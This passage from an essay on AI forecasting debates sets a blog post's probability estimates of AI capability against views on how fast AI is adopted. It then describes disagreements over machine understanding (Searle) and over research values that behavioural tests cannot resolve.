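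The last question separates what a system can do from how widely people use it. *My AI Opinions*, a blog post, gives a 50% chance that AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2034. It gives a 25% chance that AI would be doing half of those jobs less than 3 years later, and a 50% chance that it would be doing so less than 10 years later. Someone could therefore agree with the imminence position about AI's capabilities and with Kapoor and Narayanan about how quickly the economy will adopt them.

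Two other disagreements remain after the ban, and no test of behaviour can settle them. The first is about whether programs understand what they write. Someone who accepts Searle's argument denies that any program does, however well it performs, but may expect the same results as an opponent from every test in the table. The second is about values. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue many specific goals, while others want to build one system that can do almost everything, and they could still disagree after such a system existed.
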